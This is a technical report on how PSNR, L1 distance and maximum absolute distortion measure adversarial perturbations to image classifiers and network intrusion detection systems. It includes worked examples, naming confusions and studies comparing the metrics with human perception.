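# Measuring the size of adversarial changes with PSNR, L1 distance and maximum absolute distortion, in images and network traffic

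## What a distortion number is for, and where these three came from

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) puts it in the wrong category. If x is the original input and x' the altered one, the adversarial perturbation is the difference δ = x' − x, which has one number for each feature of the input. A photograph has many thousands of features, so researchers don't report δ in full. They report a distortion, which is any single number that summarises how large δ is.

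Three such numbers are common. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the average squared change with the largest value a feature can take. It is measured in decibels, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all features. Maximum absolute distortion, which many papers call the L-infinity distance, is the largest absolute change in any one feature. All three are familiar from work on images. Papers about attacks on software that inspects network traffic now use them too, but nobody looks at the input there, and it is much less clear what a small number means.

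### One image and one flow record

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, 0.007 is about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture. The 0.007 is a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the limit a researcher sets on a distortion measure while computing the attack.

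For traffic, the classifier is a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), software that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (Clements, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a gatekeeper for a machine that activates a firewall or sends an alert when it detects malicious traffic. Older systems follow rules that people write, while newer ones learn what normal traffic looks like. Many of the newer systems take flow records as input instead of the traffic itself. A flow record is a row of features that summarises one exchange between two machines, such as its duration, the number of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and their mean length.

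Take an invented record of an exchange that lasted 4 seconds and carried 20 packets with a mean length of 150 bytes, 3,000 bytes in all. Suppose a NIDS flags it as malicious. Now change the mean length to 165 bytes, leave everything else alone, and suppose the NIDS calls the row benign. This is an adversarial example in the same sense as the panda: a small change, a wrong answer. (Some systems use finer-grained input. Kitsune, the NIDS that Clements and colleagues attacked, computes over 100 statistics for each packet and the current state of its channel. The measurement problem is the same.)

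### Four questions, one number

People use a distortion number to settle at least four different things:

1. Would a person see the change?
2. Is the altered input still the same kind of thing, a picture of a panda or a working attack?
3. What did the change cost the attacker?
4. When someone compares two attacks, did both work at equal strength?

A distortion budget can be chosen to keep a change invisible or to keep the subject recognizable. These aims are easy to confuse in photographs, because a change that nobody can see, like the one to the panda, also leaves the subject recognizable. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues aimed only to keep the digits recognizable. They used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which is hardly invisible, and they do not claim that it is. They argue that each pixel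 roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

For network traffic, whether a human would notice the change mostly doesn't matter. Clements and colleagues point out that the distance between two images represents a difference someone could observe, and that this reasoning fails for network data because observing traffic bit by bit is not generally practical. It still matters whether the altered input is the same kind of thing, and here confusing the two questions does harm. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) limits the largest change in any single feature and states that this maintains the semantic validity of the traffic. That doesn't follow, because limiting each feature separately doesn't keep the features consistent with one another. In the invented record, the change from 150 to 165 bytes is modest,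 but the new row describes an impossible exchange, since 20 packets averaging 165 bytes total 3,300 bytes and the row still gives 3,000.

A change can also harm the attacker's own goal, regardless of whether it is visible or leaves the input valid. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider a spammer who starts from the email that makes the best sales pitch. Every edit that helps the message past a filter also weakens the pitch, and deleting the product's name presumably weakens it more than deleting most other words. Two edits of equal size can therefore leave the spammer with emails that sell very differently.

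The last use of a distortion number is to compare attacks. Almost any attack succeeds if the attacker may change enough, so a success rate means little without a distortion beside it. A researcher can limit every attack to the same distortion and compare success rates, or let each attack look for a small change and compare distortions at similar success rates. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), a study of networks inside vehicles, uses the second method. It compares four attacks by success rate and by three mean distortions: the number of features changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the maximum absolute distortion. Its own modified attack had the lowest distortion on all three, with a success rate of 99%, comparable to the others. Comparing attacks is the easiest use to defend because it doesn't depend on what a viewer would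 see. It only requires the same metric for every attack on the same data, although the choice of metric can still change which attack ranks best.

### PSNR: lossy image and video coding

A lossy codec makes an image or video file smaller by discarding some of the data. To judge the result, engineers compare the reconstruction with the source and treat the difference as noise. PSNR measures, in decibels, how strong the format's maximum signal (255 for 8-bit pixels) is relative to that noise. Values between 30 and 50 dB are typical for lossy compression of 8-bit material. Even in compression, PSNR is conclusive only for comparing results from the same codec, or the same type of codec, on the same content.

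*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) explains that, in attacks on images, PSNR is basically the L2 distance on another scale. The peak is nearly always the same, because most pictures contain a white pixel, and the image size contributes a constant, so only the sum of the squared changes varies. An attack that changes every pixel by a tiny amount will score worse than one might expect from the size of each change, because the squares add up over the whole picture.

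### Maximum absolute distortion: near-lossless coding

An average can hide a large error in one place. In work on wavelet image coders, Pearlman criticized methods based on the L2 distance because they average the error over the entire image and so cannot tightly bound the error of any one pixel. A picture with a high PSNR may look identical to the original, but many applications require more than visual similarity.

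Near-lossless compression deals with this by limiting the error in every pixel. The usual example is JPEG-LS, the international standard for lossless and near-lossless compression. *The LOCO-I Lossless Image Compression Algorithm* (Weinberger, Seroussi and Sapiro, 2000) describes its core algorithm. The user sets a parameter called NEAR, defined as the allowed absolute error in units of pixel intensity (*JPEG-LS Encoding*, in the documentation for pydicom, a medical imaging software library). If NEAR is 2, no pixel can change by more than two brightness levels.

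Ryan and Arnold (1998), in *A suitable distortion measure for the lossy compression of hyperspectral data*, also proposed a percentage version, the percentage maximum absolute distortion, for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow wavelength bands at each pixel. Using it, they compressed the data seventeen-fold without appreciable loss in classification accuracy. Their test is closer to the traffic case than anything in photography, because the change had to preserve a classifier's output.

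Unlike compression error, an attack is aimed at the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n features and the weights have average size m, moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 100,000 features, the output shifts by 7, while the maximum absolute distortion is still 0.007. Random errors of the same size push in both directions and largely cancel, so a distortion limit that keeps compression error harmless can still let an attacker change the output substantially.

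Their reason for using this measure on images nevertheless resembles the near-lossless one. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every change is smaller than what the sensor or file format would discard, the classifier's output should stay the same. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the measure as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change.

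Later work applied the measure to network traffic. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), for example, takes the largest change to any field in each malicious packet and averages it over all malicious packets in the test set. Its features all range from 0 to 1, so the average does too.

### L1: spam filters, then deep networks

Researchers used L1 to measure adversarial changes well before the elastic-net attacks that papers often connect it with. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduced those attacks against deep neural networks, but in 2005 Lowd and Meek had defined the spammer's cost as a weighted L1 distance: the absolute change in each feature times a weight, summed over the features. Their poster for the same work explains a weight as the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

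Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, argue that weighted L1 distance suits many adversarial problems, because how much a change matters to the attacker depends on which feature moves and how far. They allow a weight of zero for features the attacker is indifferent to and an infinite weight for features that must not change. Most later papers use L1 distance without these weights, which is equivalent to setting them all to one.

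Chen and colleagues wanted L1 for another reason. Penalising the sum of absolute changes pushes an attack towards changing few features, so L1 serves as a workable substitute for counting the changed pixels, which is awkward to optimise. They noted that attacks on deep networks had relied on L2 and L-infinity, and that nobody had explored L1 rigorously. (L1 variants of the older gradient attacks did exist, and the paper compares itself with them.) The elastic net is a mixture of an L1 and a squared L2 penalty, borrowed from statistics. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, with pixel values from 0 to 1, three of the attacks they tested fooled the classifier every time, at these average distortions:

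| Attack | L1 | L2 | Maximum absolute distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, selecting for least L1 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.03 |
| Iterative gradient attack with an L-infinity limit | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.01 |

Each attack does best on the measure it was designed to keep small. The elastic-net attack's L1 distance is about a twentieth of the gradient attack's, but its maximum absolute distortion is about 29 times as large. Which attack made the smallest change therefore depends on the measure used.

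Chen and colleagues conclude that L2 and L-infinity are insufficient for evaluating robustness. The success rates alone are weak support for this, since an attack that changes some pixels by 0.293 would be expected to succeed. The conclusion also depends on their claim that the altered images still look the same as the originals, for which they offer sample pictures as evidence. It seems safe to make the more modest claim that testing a defence against small changes to every pixel doesn't show how it handles large changes to a few pixels.

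### The case for using them anyway

*A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) describes distances of this family as easy to calculate and convenient to apply, though it criticises them for matching human vision poorly. They can be computed without recruiting viewers, and they are also easy to optimise against. Under a limit on maximum absolute distortion, the best step against a linear approximation of the classifier's error has a closed form, which moves every feature up or down by ε, and a single backward pass through the network gives the directions. This makes it practical to generate thousands of attacks and train on them.

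Shared measures also make it easier to compare results across papers. Carlini and Wagner chose L0, L2 and L-infinity largely because most earlier work had used one of them. They also state their scale, on which switching a greyscale pixel from fully off to fully on counts as a change of 1.0, not 255.

Most of all, a fixed budget makes the claim "this classifier is robust" refutable. The claim now means that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within ε of the original, so one counterexample disproves it. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks under the same distances and succeeded on every image. Without an agreed distance, the defenders could have replied that the new attacks changed the images more.

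In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner give the standard caveat: "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". They decline to say which metric is best and leave finding a good one to future research. They also note that each domain needs its own distance. They justify the usual image distances by citing earlier work suggesting that these roughly approximate perceived difference, which does not apply to flow records.

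Clements and colleagues faced this problem and kept the distances, measuring them between feature vectors. They suggested that the number of altered features might suit traffic better than the other measures. The attack that altered the fewest features changed 1.38 on average. They judged that an attacker who understands Kitsune's feature extraction could feasibly craft traffic with the required features, but their experiments altered the features directly, so the 1.38 does not measure changes to packets.

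## Computing the three measures on one example

All three measures start from the same list of changes, one for each feature. Take a record with n = 100 features, each running from 0 to 1. (Getting traffic features onto such a scale is a problem of its own, which comes later.) Write δᵢ for the change to feature i. Then:

- MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n
- PSNR = 10 log10(peak² / MSE)
- L1 distance = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
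- maximum absolute distortion = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes and is used here mainly to compute PSNR. If nothing changed, MSE is zero and PSNR is infinite.

The peak in this example is 1. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) defines the peak as the dynamic range of the allowable intensities, meaning the width of the scale. This equals the largest value only when the scale starts at zero. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) describes image classifiers whose preprocessing maps pixels from 0–255 to a range from −1 to 1. The peak on that scale is 2, and using 1 instead lowers every PSNR by 6 dB.

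It also matters which version of the altered input goes into the subtraction. Attack algorithms work with decimals, but common image formats store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker has to round. Petrov and Hospedales warn that rounding can undo the attack. It changes the distortion too. A rise of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale is 2.55 brightness levels, which rounds to 3. If every pixel rises by that much, the maximum goes from 0.01 to 0.0118 and PSNR falls from 40 to 38.6 dB. The numbers to report are those for the rounded input, because that is the one the classifier receives. (A more mundane trap is that subtracting unsigned 8-bit arrays in many programming tools wraps around, so a drop of 2 levels comes out as a rise of 254. Convert to decimals first.)

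### Five changes to the same record

Here are five ways to alter the 100-feature record:

| Change | PSNR | L1 | Maximum absolute distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every feature moves by 0.01 | 40 dB | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| B: one feature moves by 0.1 | 40 dB | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C: four features move by 0.05 | 40 dB | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| D: one feature moves by 1.0 | 20 dB | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E: every feature moves by 0.1 | 20 dB | 10 | 0.1 |

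The squared changes add up to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 for A, 0.1² = 0.01 for B and 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01 for C. Dividing each sum by 100 gives an MSE of 0.0001, so all three have a PSNR of 10 log10(1 / 0.0001) = 40 dB.

So PSNR does not distinguish a small change to every feature from a change ten times as large to a single feature. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, make the same criticism of Euclidean (L2) distance, which limits neither how a change is spread over the pixels nor how many pixels are changed. L1 distance and maximum absolute distortion do separate A, B and C, but they rank them in opposite orders. B is the smallest change by L1 distance, and A is the smallest by maximum distortion.

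L1 and the maximum also miss some differences. D has the same L1 distance as A, although D moves one feature from one end of its range to the other and A makes only tiny changes. Their PSNRs differ by 20 dB. E has the same maximum as B, although E makes B's change to all 100 features. Petrov and Hospedales point out that, in an image, changing one pixel by 100 levels gives the same maximum as changing every pixel by 100 levels. Their images are 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all. The PSNR is 8.1 dB if every value changes by 100 levels and 59.9 dB if only one does.

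A and B are the extreme cases at 40 dB. If S is the sum of the squared changes, the L1 distance lies between √S and √(nS), and the maximum lies between √(S/n) and √S. With n = 100 and S = 0.01, L1 is between 0.1 and 1.0 and the maximum is between 0.01 and 0.1. B has the lowest L1 and the highest maximum because it concentrates the whole change in one feature, while A has the reverse because it spreads the change evenly.

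These intervals widen quickly as n grows. A picture with 150,528 values and a PSNR of 40 dB has S of about 15, which is enough for 15 colour values to change from the minimum to the maximum, so a good PSNR puts no useful limit on the largest single change in an input of this size.

### How the measures constrain one another

**PSNR and L2.** The L2 distance is √S, so MSE is L2² / n. Putting this into the formula for PSNR gives

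PSNR = 20 log10(peak) + 10 log10(n) − 20 log10(L2).

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* points out a link between PSNR and L2 distance. The formula makes that link exact, and we can check it against the paper's published results. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, the L2 attacks had a budget of 0.5, for which the formula gives 34.87 + 6.02 = 40.89 dB. The paper's table lists 40.8943 dB for both of its L2 attacks, and the same figure for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. The PSNR of these attacks can therefore be calculated from the budget alone. Wang and Bovik note more generally that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different dynamic ranges, but otherwise contains no information that MSE doesn't.

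PSNR is logarithmic, so a moderate gap in decibels can mean a huge difference in error. A tenfold increase in MSE lowers PSNR by 10 dB. Doubling every change lowers it by 6 dB, and doubling the number of changed features, each moving by the same amount as before, lowers it by 3 dB. Petrov and Hospedales ran several attacks on one sample image and recorded the normalised MSE at which each began to fool the classifier. It was 0.00000796 for DeepFool, which moves the image towards the nearest boundary between classes, and 0.0948 for an attack that only reduces contrast. With a peak of 1, these convert to 51 dB and 10 dB, for errors that differ by a factor of about 12,000.

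**MSE, L1 and the maximum.** Each squared change is |δᵢ| × |δᵢ|, and the second factor can't exceed the maximum. Replace it by the maximum in every term, add up the terms and divide by n:

MSE ≤ L1 × maximum / n.

The two sides are equal when every changed feature moved by the same amount, as in all five rows of the table. Otherwise, the MSE is below the bound. For example, if one feature moves by 0.1 and the other 99 by 0.01, L1 is 1.09 and the maximum is 0.1, so the MSE can be at most 0.00109. The true MSE is 0.000199. The inequality therefore implies a PSNR of at least 29.6 dB, while the actual PSNR is 37.0 dB.

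The maximum must be at least n × MSE / L1, which gives a lower bound when a paper doesn't report the maximum itself. In one CIFAR-10 test, *Multiple Perturbation Attack* uses an L1 attack with a budget of 12 and reports an average PSNR of 30.98 dB. With a peak of 1, that PSNR corresponds to a sum of squared changes of about 2.45, and 2.45 / 12 is 0.20. So in at least one of those images, some colour value changed by about a fifth of its range or more.

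Dividing L1 by the maximum gives the smallest number of features that can have changed. For A, B and C the quotients are 100, 1 and 4, which are the exact numbers of features changed. The iterative gradient attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison had an average L1 distance of 864.2 and a maximum of 0.01, so it must typically have altered tens of thousands of values per photograph.

**The minimum PSNR implied by a budget.** Suppose an attack keeps the maximum at or below ε. No squared change can exceed ε², so neither can their average, and

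PSNR ≥ 20 log10(peak / ε),

which with a peak of 1 is −20 log10 ε. A budget of 0.01 guarantees at least 40 dB, and a budget of 0.1 at least 20 dB. The number of features doesn't enter into it.

Real attacks vary in how close they come to the minimum PSNR implied by their cap on the maximum change. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* set this cap at 0.03 for CIFAR-10, which implies at least 30.46 dB. The two attacks that worked under this limit averaged 31.16 and 30.75 dB, so they changed nearly every pixel by nearly the full amount allowed. Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection*, found a much wider spread. They altered photographs of places such as hospitals and churches so that classifiers could not infer the kind of place, and they capped the change at 16 of 255 levels, which implies at least 24.0 dB. Attacks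 under that cap averaged from 29.4 to 43.3 dB. The typical (root-mean-square) change is about 8.6 levels at the lower figure and under 2 at the higher one, so the cap alone would have described most of these attacks poorly.

A loose limit on maximum distortion guarantees only a low PSNR. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) discuss a public competition to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, in which the organisers allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. This limit guarantees a PSNR of at least 10.5 dB. It also excluded attacks that make a few larger changes, and Sharma and Chen object that it discourages any attack designed around another measure. Change D from the table would break the competition's rule, but changing every feature in the record by 0.3 would satisfy it, even though the L1 distance would be 30 times as large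 as for D and the PSNR about 9.5 dB lower.

A cap on the maximum allows an attack to change every feature but does not require it to. Change B satisfies a cap of 0.1 with 99 features untouched. Zhou and colleagues write that attacks of this type must change every pixel and colour channel. The usual algorithms do so because changing more features within the cap does not raise the maximum. Zhou and colleagues' own results suggest that much of this change is unnecessary. Their method starts from a change with a small L2 distance, finds the pixels that contribute little to fooling the classifier, and resets them. On handwritten digits, this left 47% of the pixels unaltered and cut the L2 distance by 8.1%.

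### Swapping changes and reversing signs

Reporting all three measures together distinguishes A, B, C, D and E in the table, because each has a different combination of values. But no combination of the three can show the sign of a change or which feature it affects. Each formula uses δᵢ only as |δᵢ| or δᵢ², so reversing the sign of a change leaves all three values the same. Each formula also takes a sum or a maximum over all the features, which doesn't depend on the order of the terms, so swapping the changes of any two features has no effect either.

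Many different perturbations have the same three values. Change C moves four features out of 100 by 0.05 each. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose the four features and 16 ways to choose which of them go up and which go down, so 62,739,600 different perturbations have a PSNR of 40 dB, an L1 distance of 0.2 and a maximum absolute distortion of 0.05. The number is slightly lower if some features are already near the end of their range.

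Wang and Bovik describe the same limitation as a list of assumptions that an engineer makes by choosing MSE or any other distance in this family. These include that the signs of the errors don't matter, that all samples are equally important, and that the relationship between the error and the original is irrelevant. To demonstrate the point about signs, they add a constant to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and randomly add or subtract the same constant at each pixel in another. The MSE is 400 for both copies, and every other distance in the family is also the same for both, but the copies look drastically different.

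The invented flow record from earlier (20 packets, a mean length of 150 bytes, 3,000 bytes in total) illustrates this for data that nobody views. If the mean rises to 165 and the total to 3,300, the record is still consistent. If the mean rises to 165 but the total falls to 2,700, no exchange could produce the record, because 20 packets with that mean must total 3,300 bytes. The two changes differ only in the sign of one δᵢ, so PSNR, L1 distance and maximum absolute distortion are the same for both.

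Lowd and Meek's weighted L1 distance solves part of the problem, because moving a change from a low-weight feature to a high-weight one raises the total. The sign of a change still makes no difference, since increasing a feature by one unit adds as much to the total as decreasing it by one. Weights also would not have caught the impossible record, because the weighted distance still treats each feature separately.

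### Adding features that nobody changed

PSNR has a further peculiarity, which comes from the division by n. Suppose a traffic dataset has 41 features, and an analyst splits the ones that hold categories, such as the protocol, into separate columns of zeros and ones, so that the record now has 122. Suppose also that the attack leaves the categories alone. The squared changes add up to the same total as before, but the average now runs over 122 columns, and PSNR rises by

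10 log10(122 / 41) = 4.7 dB.

Two papers that apply the same attack to the same traffic can therefore report PSNRs nearly 5 dB apart just because they encode the categories differently, even though the L1 distance and maximum absolute distortion are the same.

The effect is much larger when the images differ in size. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* reports 40.89 dB for its L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 63.71 dB for those on ImageNet. The L2 budget on ImageNet was half as large, which accounts for 6.0 dB of the gap. Nearly all of the other 16.8 dB arises because ImageNet images have roughly fifty times as many values, so the same kind of change is averaged over more of them.

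L1 has the opposite sensitivity. If the attack moves every column by 0.01, going from 41 columns to 122 raises the L1 distance from 0.41 to 1.22, while PSNR stays at 40 dB. Only the maximum distortion is unaffected in both cases. Comparing distortions between datasets requires knowing the number of features, n, and for PSNR it also helps to know how many of them the attack could change.

### MAD, and L1 distances that are really averages

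Names cause more trouble here than the arithmetic. The abbreviation MAD is the worst offender. Some authors use it for the maximum absolute deviation, the measure this report calls maximum absolute distortion. Petrov and Hospedales use it for the mean absolute distance, which is L1 divided by n. Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues print a MAD column right beside PSNR, but theirs is Most Apparent Distortion, a model of perceived image quality. And in *MadNet* (2019) the letters stand for "maximal adversarial distortion", which isn't a measurement at all: it is a principle for training a classifier so that an attacker needs as large a change as possible. (Statisticians have yet another MAD, the median absolute deviation.)

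Confusing the maximum with the mean can seriously misstate the size of a change. Both are 0.01 for change A, so the mix-up would go unnoticed, but for change B the maximum is 0.1 and the mean is 0.001, a hundredfold difference. An undefined "MAD of 0.01" could describe a record in which no feature moved by more than 0.01, or it could describe change D, in which one feature crossed its entire range.

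The maximum also has other names. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* calls its average of per-packet maxima "aggregate perturbation", though the term sounds like a sum over features.

With L1, it is often unclear whether the number is a sum or a mean. Clements and colleagues describe it as the total absolute perturbation across the input, which is a sum, but software often computes something else. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced a widely used toolkit for generating adversarial examples, lists a "Mean Absolute Distance" that divides the sum by the number of features. The toolkit's documentation also calls this MAE, for mean absolute error. Perceptron, a toolkit for benchmarking robustness, divides each change by the width of the feature's allowed range, takes the mean, and prints the result as "normalized MAE". On the 0–1 record,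 both calculations give 0.01 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.002 for C, where the L1 distances are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing by n also makes the result depend on the number of unchanged features, so going from 41 columns to 122 with the same changes cuts the mean to a third.

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025), which proposes a way to detect adversarial images from compact fingerprints, reports L1 as a percentage of the largest possible distance. It uses an "asymmetric" version of L1, which adds up the increases and decreases separately and keeps the larger total. Unlike ordinary L1, this measure depends on the signs of the changes. On the 100-feature record, change A scores 1% if every feature goes up, but 0.5% if half go up and half go down. An ordinary mean can be converted back to the L1 distance by multiplying it by n, and also by the width of the range if the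 software divided by it. An asymmetric percentage can't be converted back because it leaves out the smaller total.

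## How well the measures match what people see in images

PSNR, L1 distance and maximum absolute distortion do not depend on where in a picture a change falls or whether it makes a pixel lighter or darker, though both may well matter to viewers. Several groups of researchers have tested the measures by showing people altered images and comparing their answers with the measured values.

### Eighteen viewers and 360 altered photographs

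For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) attacked each of twelve ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths, producing 360 altered images with changes ranging from invisible to very obvious. Four of the methods limit the maximum distortion. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, search for a small change without that limit. Eighteen non-expert viewers saw each altered image beside its original, in a room with controlled lighting, and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

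The researchers then compared the average ratings with fifteen image-quality metrics and with L0, L2 and maximum absolute distortion. They used several statistics, including rank correlation, which (ignoring its sign) is 1 if a measure ranks the images exactly as viewers did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Among the quality metrics, Most Apparent Distortion did best at 0.973. PSNR and L2 tied at 0.958. Maximum absolute distortion came last by a wide margin, at 0.645. The study did not include L1.

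PSNR and L2 had to tie because they always rank images of the same size in the same order. Their tie is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that distances like L2 are unsuitable and that the quality metrics do better because they model human vision. PSNR doesn't model human vision, yet it beat most of the metrics that do. The study does show that maximum absolute distortion is a poor guide to visibility when the images come from different kinds of attack.

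The high correlations are also partly due to how widely the changes vary in strength. If some changes are invisible and others are very annoying, almost any measure of total change will rank them roughly correctly. Someone who computes a PSNR usually wants to know whether one particular weak change is visible, and a correlation over the whole range is little help in judging that.

### Twenty attacks and 30,369 judgements

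*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers implemented 20 attacks on six image collections, scored the results with 24 measures, and collected 30,369 judgements from computer science students. Half of the attacks alter the input to a trained classifier. The rest are backdoor attacks, which tamper with the classifier so that it responds to a trigger such as a small patch or a colour filter.

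(They first tried Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk. The workers reported a difference about half the time, both for identical pairs and for completely different ones, so Liu and colleagues gave up on it.)

The students worked under three conditions. Some saw each altered image beside its original, some saw three unaltered images from the same collection for reference, and some had no reference at all. These are the rank correlations, without their signs, between each measure and how often students noticed an attack:

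| Measure | Original alongside | Similar images for reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| L1 distance | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Maximum absolute distortion | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

SSIM and LPIPS are newer measures designed to imitate human judgement. When people could see the original image alongside the altered one, PSNR matched their judgements slightly better than either, and no other measure among the 24 clearly beat it. When people could not see the original, every measure in the table did much worse.

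Distortion measures compare a changed image with its original, so they can show a large change that viewers miss when they see only the changed image. The clearest case is a backdoor attack that applies an Instagram filter. Its average PSNR was 12.6 dB, the lowest of all, and students noticed the change 98.6% of the time when they saw the image beside the original. Without the original, they flagged it only 33% to 39% of the time, because it looks like an ordinary filtered photograph.

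L1 scores badly in the table largely because the table mixes different kinds of change. A black-and-white square in the corner of a picture has less than half the L1 distance of the faint noise from projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that limits the maximum distortion. When students saw the altered image beside the original, they noticed patch attacks 92.7% of the time on average, compared with 62.0% for noise attacks on trained classifiers. When Liu and colleagues looked only at noise attacks, with similar images for reference, L1's score rose to 0.78 and PSNR's to 0.80.

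The maximum fell to 0.05 in that comparison. This is partly an artefact, since six of the twelve noise attacks had the same limit of 8/255 and so hardly differed in their maximum. But the measure was also misleading for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had a higher average maximum than those six but was the one students noticed least often when they saw the altered image beside the original.

### A large maximum with a small L1 distance

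Sharma and Chen argued against using maximum absolute distortion in 2017, based on tests with handwritten digits. They compared the elastic-net attack, which keeps L1 distance small, with PGD at the same maximum distortion of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average L1 distance was 19 for the elastic-net attack and 270 for PGD. In their sample pictures, the elastic-net digits look much cleaner. PGD leaves visible noise even at a maximum of 0.3, and at high settings it appears to turn a 1 into a 3, though they acknowledge that this is not entirely clear.

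At those settings, however, PGD fooled the defended classifier 99.9% of the time and the elastic-net attack only 39.9%. A fairer comparison uses a stronger elastic-net setting, which succeeded 99.6% of the time. Its L1 distance was 58, still about a fifth of PGD's, but its maximum distortion was 0.999, so some pixels went almost all the way from black to white or white to black.

Sharma and Chen judged visibility from example pictures, without a panel of viewers. A few flipped pixels on a plain background may be easy to spot even when the digit is readable, so the pictures are better evidence that the digits stay readable than that the changes go unnoticed. The patches in *Hide and Seek* are a reason not to replace maximum distortion with L1 distance, since a patch can have a small L1 distance and still be obvious.

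### Why the same number can look different

The two copies in Wang and Bovik's demonstration look so different because the eye responds to the relations between neighbouring pixels. The constant shift leaves edges and textures as they were, while the random one disturbs them. The visibility of noise also depends on its surroundings. Liu and colleagues found it very noticeable against a clear sky or a white wall and harder to spot in a complicated scene.

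The location of a change can affect how visible it is, even when comparing attacks that each alter only a small region. *IAP* (2025) tested an attack that optimizes a patch's position and pattern to make it hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with clean ones, and could also answer that both looked clean. They identified the new patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches made with a version of PGD.

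*Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way to protect photographs from being turned into fake videos. It changes the photographs in Lab, a colour space designed to follow human perception more closely than red, green and blue (RGB) values do. The paper argues that PSNR and SSIM, when computed on RGB values, penalise colour shifts that people barely notice. The argument is plausible, but it also favours the paper's own method, which had the lowest SSIM of the six it compared.

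PSNR may mislead most when an attack changes an image's geometry. WaNet, one of the attacks in *Hide and Seek*, bends the image slightly. Its mean squared error was about twelve times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, because shifting an edge slightly changes the pixels along it a great deal. But when students saw the altered images beside the originals, they noticed the two attacks at similar rates, 28.5% for WaNet and 23.3% for Carlini and Wagner's.

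### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is the best-known attempt to account for some of this. Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published it in 2004. It compares two pictures area by area in luminance, contrast and structure, as *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, summarises it. The score runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. For one area, the usual formula is

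SSIM = (2μμ' + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((μ² + μ'² + C₁)(σ² + σ'² + C₂)),

where μ and μ' are the mean brightness before and after the change, σ² and σ'² are the variances, and c is the covariance between the two versions. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas (6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images at the usual settings). The score for a picture is the average over its areas.

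Suppose an area has a mean brightness of 128, and every pixel changes by 20 levels. The squared error is 400 per pixel and the PSNR is 22.1 dB, whatever the signs and whatever the area looks like. SSIM does depend on them:

| Area | Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or textured | every pixel 20 levels brighter | 22.1 dB | 0.99 |
| Textured (standard deviation 50) | randomly up or down by 20 | 22.1 dB | 0.93 |
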